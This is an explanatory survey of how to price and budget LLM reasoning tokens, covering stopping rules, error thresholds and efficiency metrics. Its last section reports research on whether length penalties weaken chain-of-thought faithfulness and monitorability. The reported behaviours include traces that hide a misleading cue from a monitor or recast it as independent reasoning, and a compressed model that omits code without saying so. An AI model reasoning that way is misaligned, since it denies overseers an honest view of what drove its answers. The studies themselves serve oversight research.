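Suppose a right answer is worth V and a wrong one does K in damage. Turning a wrong answer into a right one then gains V + K, so λ is the token cost divided by V + K. With V = $0.50 and K = $4.50, λ falls to 0.002 and the three questions get 20,000 tokens.

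That holds only if the system must answer. The model gets question C right at most 10% of the time, however long it reasons, so answering loses about $4 on average. If declining costs nothing, an answer is worth giving only when its chance of being right exceeds K/(V + K), here 90%. Accuracy on question B just reaches 90% at 8,000 tokens, so answering it would only break even before paying for the tokens. The system should therefore spend 4,000 tokens on A, for an expected profit of $0.21, and decline B and C without reasoning about them. Costly errors justify more reasoning only on questions the model can nearly always get right.

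Some tasks have two kinds of error that differ in seriousness, such as accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions auditable, sets a stopping threshold for each, following the statistician Abraham Wald. If α is the allowed chance of accepting a false claim and β that of rejecting a true one, the system accepts when the odds in favour of the claim reach (1 − β)/α and rejects when they fall to β/(1 − α). With α = 1% and β = 10%, those odds are 90 to 1 in favour and about 10 to 1 against. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, each vote for the claim multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The system therefore accepts when votes for the claim lead by 12 and rejects when votes against it lead by 6. If the samples are independent, no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer of them on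 average. Samples from one model often share mistakes, so the real error rates would be higher.

### Fixed spending, fixed price or fixed errors

An operator can hold total token use, λ, or the error rate constant, and the choice matters when conditions change. In the earlier example, easy questions need 1,000 tokens and hard ones need 7,000. On an ordinary day, the system receives 1,000 questions, half of them hard, uses 4 million tokens, and answers 77.5% correctly. The table shows two other days, one when three quarters of the questions are hard and one when traffic doubles.

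| What stays fixed | Harder questions | Double traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, 4 million tokens | 60.2% right, 4.0 million tokens | 66.1% right, 4.0 million tokens |
| λ, 0.02 per thousand tokens | 68.8% right, 5.5 million tokens | 77.5% right, 8.0 million tokens |
| Errors, at most 22.5% of questions | 55.6% right, 21.9% declined, 4.0 million tokens | 77.5% right, 8.0 million tokens |

If a correct answer is worth $0.50 and tokens cost $10 per million, fixing λ is better on both days than fixing spending. On the harder day, it costs $15 more and yields 86 more correct answers, worth $43. But if the servers can generate only 4 million tokens a day, the extra requests wait in a queue. λ should then rise to about 0.057, the threshold found earlier for hard questions. This is equivalent to a token price of about $29 per million.

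The error limit has a different effect on the harder day because reasoning alone cannot meet it. Even with 7,000 tokens on every hard question, 31% of the answers would be wrong, so the system has to decline some questions. A-DLP uses a related approach, an adaptive penalty that holds training accuracy near a reference level.

An error limit also implies a value for a correct answer, which the operator can check. At $10 per million tokens, requiring 1.89 expected correct answers on A, B and C makes sense if a correct answer is worth $0.40 to $1.00, while requiring 1.95 makes sense only if it is worth at least $2.

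### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is a standard economic analysis of this choice. It compares a planner who sets a price with one who sets a quantity. The results are identical under certainty. When there is uncertainty, a fixed price lets producers adjust the quantity to what they learn later, while a fixed quantity keeps the total predictable.

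For reasoning, the operator is the planner and the questions are users of a scarce good, a case that Weitzman covers in a footnote. Let b be the rate at which the value of another thousand tokens falls as a question gets more of them, and d the rate at which the operator's cost of another thousand rises. If that value differs from the forecast by a random amount with variance σ², fixing the price is better than fixing the amount by

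σ²(b − d) / (2b²).

Suppose b and σ are both half a cent. If the operator rents compute at a constant price, d is zero, and fixing the price gains a quarter of a cent per question over fixing the amount. If each extra thousand tokens costs a cent more than the last, as it might on crowded servers, fixing the amount is better by a quarter of a cent. By this formula, a fixed λ is the better choice for rented compute and a spending limit is better for scarce hardware.

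A price does even better with many independent users, because the good goes to whoever gains most from it. Weitzman also describes a hybrid that fixes the total and uses a market price to allocate it. A token pool with one λ for all its questions works this way, which suits a shared bill but not delay. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of the theory, likewise concludes that tradable amounts are never the most efficient choice when the benefits of different goods are independent.

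The analogy has three limits. The formula assumes smooth curves, and Weitzman notes that without convexity there may be no price that leads to a given amount, as happened with 8,000 tokens in the three-question example. He adds that the comparison is irrelevant if the planner can adjust continually and producers respond at once. An operator who sets λ at run time comes close to this, because they can raise λ as queues grow. Finally, a firm learns its own costs, whereas a system only predicts what a question would gain from more tokens.

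### Stopping rules with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a tolerable error rate, then uses data to choose the confidence threshold for stopping. The data are needed because a threshold of 0.8 on a confidence score does not mean an error rate of 20%. The ICML 2026 programme lists the paper as *Compute When Worth It*.

After each paragraph of reasoning, the system makes the model answer and scores the model's confidence. It returns the answer if the score reaches an upper threshold and gives up if the score falls to a lower one. The lower threshold rises along an S-shaped curve as the model uses tokens, so the longer the model reasons, the more confident it must be to continue. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens, for example, the lower threshold might be 0.04 at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000.

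The two thresholds have different losses. The upper threshold's loss is 1 if the system stops confidently on a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The lower threshold's loss, when the system gives up, is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If the model would have been right at three of ten remaining steps, the loss is 0.3.

Calibration uses a set of n questions with known answers. For each confidence score and threshold, Wang and colleagues compute the average loss and add a safety margin,

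√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. They keep the settings whose total is within the user's tolerance ε and choose the one that wastes the fewest steps. They set the upper threshold first, then the lower one. Small calibration sets are expensive: with δ = 10% and 50 questions the margin is 15 percentage points, so a tolerance of 20% permits an observed loss of only 5%. With 1,000 questions the margin is 3.4 points.

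The guarantee covers average loss on new questions of the same kind, with probability at least 1 − δ, and assumes that the loss changes steadily with the threshold. It has some gaps:

- It does not limit the overall error rate. A question that runs to the maximum length without reaching either threshold adds nothing to the loss, even if its answer is wrong.
- Choosing among several confidence scores calls for a larger margin, 19 points instead of 15 for four scores and 50 questions. The experiments used the smaller one.
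- The loss formula counts confident errors among all questions, but the paper's appendix counts errors among answered questions. Giving up can raise the second rate. If the system would have given 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and it gives up on 40 of the first and 5 of the second, the error rate among its answers rises from 20% to 27%.

The main test ran Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, with 40 random sets of 50 calibration questions. Test losses stayed below the user's tolerance with the margin, but many runs exceeded the tolerance without the margin, especially for the lower threshold.

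Wang and colleagues then mixed questions the model could and could not solve. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold alone gave most of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit, so adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. Choosing the most efficient score for each tolerance also helped on four models. On Qwen3-8B, that score consistently came from a probe trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. Those problems make up nearly all of the test set, so the probe's advantage there may not carry over to new problems.

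The method is less reliable when the questions change after calibration. When it was calibrated on short traces and tested on long ones, the lower threshold failed to control risk because its schedule depends on trace length. Losses stayed within tolerance in a test that switched between AIME and graduate science questions, though the theory does not guarantee this. *CURVE* instead adjusts its thresholds during use, estimating risk from separate verifiers rather than known answers.

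Other methods define the error differently. *CATS* chooses between effort levels to keep the chance of a wrong answer below the user's limit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) counts only questions that full reasoning would have answered correctly and early stopping gets wrong. If full reasoning gets 70 of 100 questions right, and stopping early gets four of those wrong but two others right, the risk is 4% and accuracy falls by two points. The drop in accuracy cannot exceed this risk. The measure suits hard questions, where a limit on all errors may be impossible to meet.

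### Why accuracy per token is a poor objective

Researchers often sum up a method in one ratio, such as accuracy divided by tokens. Maximising that ratio favours very short reasoning, because extra tokens raise it only if they add more accuracy per token than the average so far. Lin and colleagues give accuracy more weight by dividing its square by tokens. *Meta-R1* (2025) divides accuracy by √(1 + L/Lmax), where L is the number of tokens used and Lmax is the model's maximum. The table compares all three ratios with net value at λ = 0.02 for question B, with Lmax set to 8,000.

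| Tokens | Accuracy per thousand tokens | Accuracy squared per thousand tokens | Square-root version | Accuracy minus λ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **0.40** | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | **0.18** | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.16 | **0.65** | 0.72 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.64 | **0.74** |

Each measure gives a different best length, and only the last uses the value of an answer. If Lmax were 32,000, the square-root version would give 8,000 tokens, even though the question and the token price were the same. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) proposes a score in which token savings cannot fully offset lost accuracy, but it bases its weight on the baseline's accuracy, which doesn't indicate how much an answer is worth.

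Ratios are useful when tokens can be spread over many questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) interprets correct answers per thousand tokens as the output of a fixed token budget. With unlimited questions like B and no penalty for wrong answers, 8,000 tokens yield 3.2 correct answers if spread over eight questions and 0.9 if spent on one. An operator who must answer one particular question can't spread the tokens this way.

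*Taming Scylla* (2026) uses the inverse, cost divided by success rate, as the expected cost of one correct solution. This makes sense for programs that tests can check. Eight independent 1,000-token attempts at B would produce at least one right answer 98% of the time, compared with 90% for one 8,000-token attempt.

A ratio also doesn't show how much of an improvement came from higher accuracy and how much from fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues report gains of up to 193.8% in accuracy squared divided by tokens. Raising accuracy by 70%, the largest accuracy gain they report, would increase this score by 189% with no tokens saved, while cutting tokens by 39% at the same accuracy would increase it by 64%.

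### Comparing methods at equal cost

Running each method at several settings and comparing accuracy at equal token use is more informative. Suppose an old method scores 70% with 2,000 tokens and 80% with 6,000, and a new one scores 74% with 3,000. Randomly sending three quarters of the questions to the old method's short setting and the rest to its long one would also use 3,000 tokens on average and would score 72.5%. The new method's advantage at equal token use is therefore 1.5 points. It has the highest net value only when λ is between 0.02 and 0.04 per thousand tokens. At $10 per million tokens, this means a correct answer is worth $0.25 to $0.50.

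The comparison should use the cost that matters to the user, such as elapsed time. Liu and colleagues sampled short traces in parallel from their DLER-trained 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with the original model over the same elapsed time. The DLER-trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 27% higher. Measuring only the length of a single response would not have shown this advantage.

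Single answers and majority votes also need separate curves. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that in mathematics and programming, the accuracy of single answers peaked at an intermediate length, while the accuracy of the model's most common answer kept rising as length increased. The best length penalty for single answers may therefore be too strong for majority votes.

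Wang and colleagues point out that such a curve is enough to compare stopping rules, but an operator still has to choose one point on it.

### Do length penalties make reasoning less informative?

People and monitoring software read reasoning traces to find out how a model reached its answer. If a length penalty makes the traces less useful for this, a λ based only on accuracy and token prices is too high.

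In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with ThinkPrune's cap, L1's requested lengths and Kimi k1.5's length reward. They first measured faithfulness as how much a trace helps other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. If those predictions are right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% with it, the trace closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction.

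This score fell in 11 of 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened traces by about 70% and cut the score from 38.4% to around 21%. But Kimi's reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Most of the losses occurred because models answered less consistently, and no explanation could make inconsistent answers predictable. In a diabetes task, one Olmo3-7B model still cited glucose as the main risk factor after training, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The main comparisons are with the original models, so some of the change may come from the mathematics training itself.

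The second test measured whether a monitor could tell from the trace that a cue had changed the answer. The monitor could still detect the influence of a user's opinions in traces up to 70% shorter. Misleading cues in medical questions became much harder to detect at L1's tightest setting, 512 tokens, where the detection score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 1. Some traces omitted the cue, and others presented it as support for a conclusion reached on medical grounds.

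There is also evidence that length penalties help. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a write-up of experiments by Luc Feron and a collaborator, used Arora and Zanette's reward and planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the share whose traces disclosed reliance on the hint rose with the strength of the penalty. At the strongest penalty, the shorter length of the traces accounted for only about 41% of the increase. Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they counted traces that mentioned the hint even if they went on to dismiss it. The models were small, and brevity had other side effects. In two code-editing tasks, the most compressed model often left out code it should have copied, and its traces did not reveal the decision.

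Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier tests whose results also conflict. In one, a length penalty had no consistent effect on monitoring, and in the other, a penalty reduced monitoring in toy tasks.

Comparisons between existing models suggest that shorter traces may also be less useful to weaker models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 84,396 traces from 12 models to weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and wrote fairly short traces, but they ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking's much longer traces ranked first. The models differ in many ways besides trace length, so this does not show that a penalty would make a given model's traces less useful. Illegible traces also occur in models that weren't trained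 for brevity. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found nonsensical phrases and random words in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which often write at great length.
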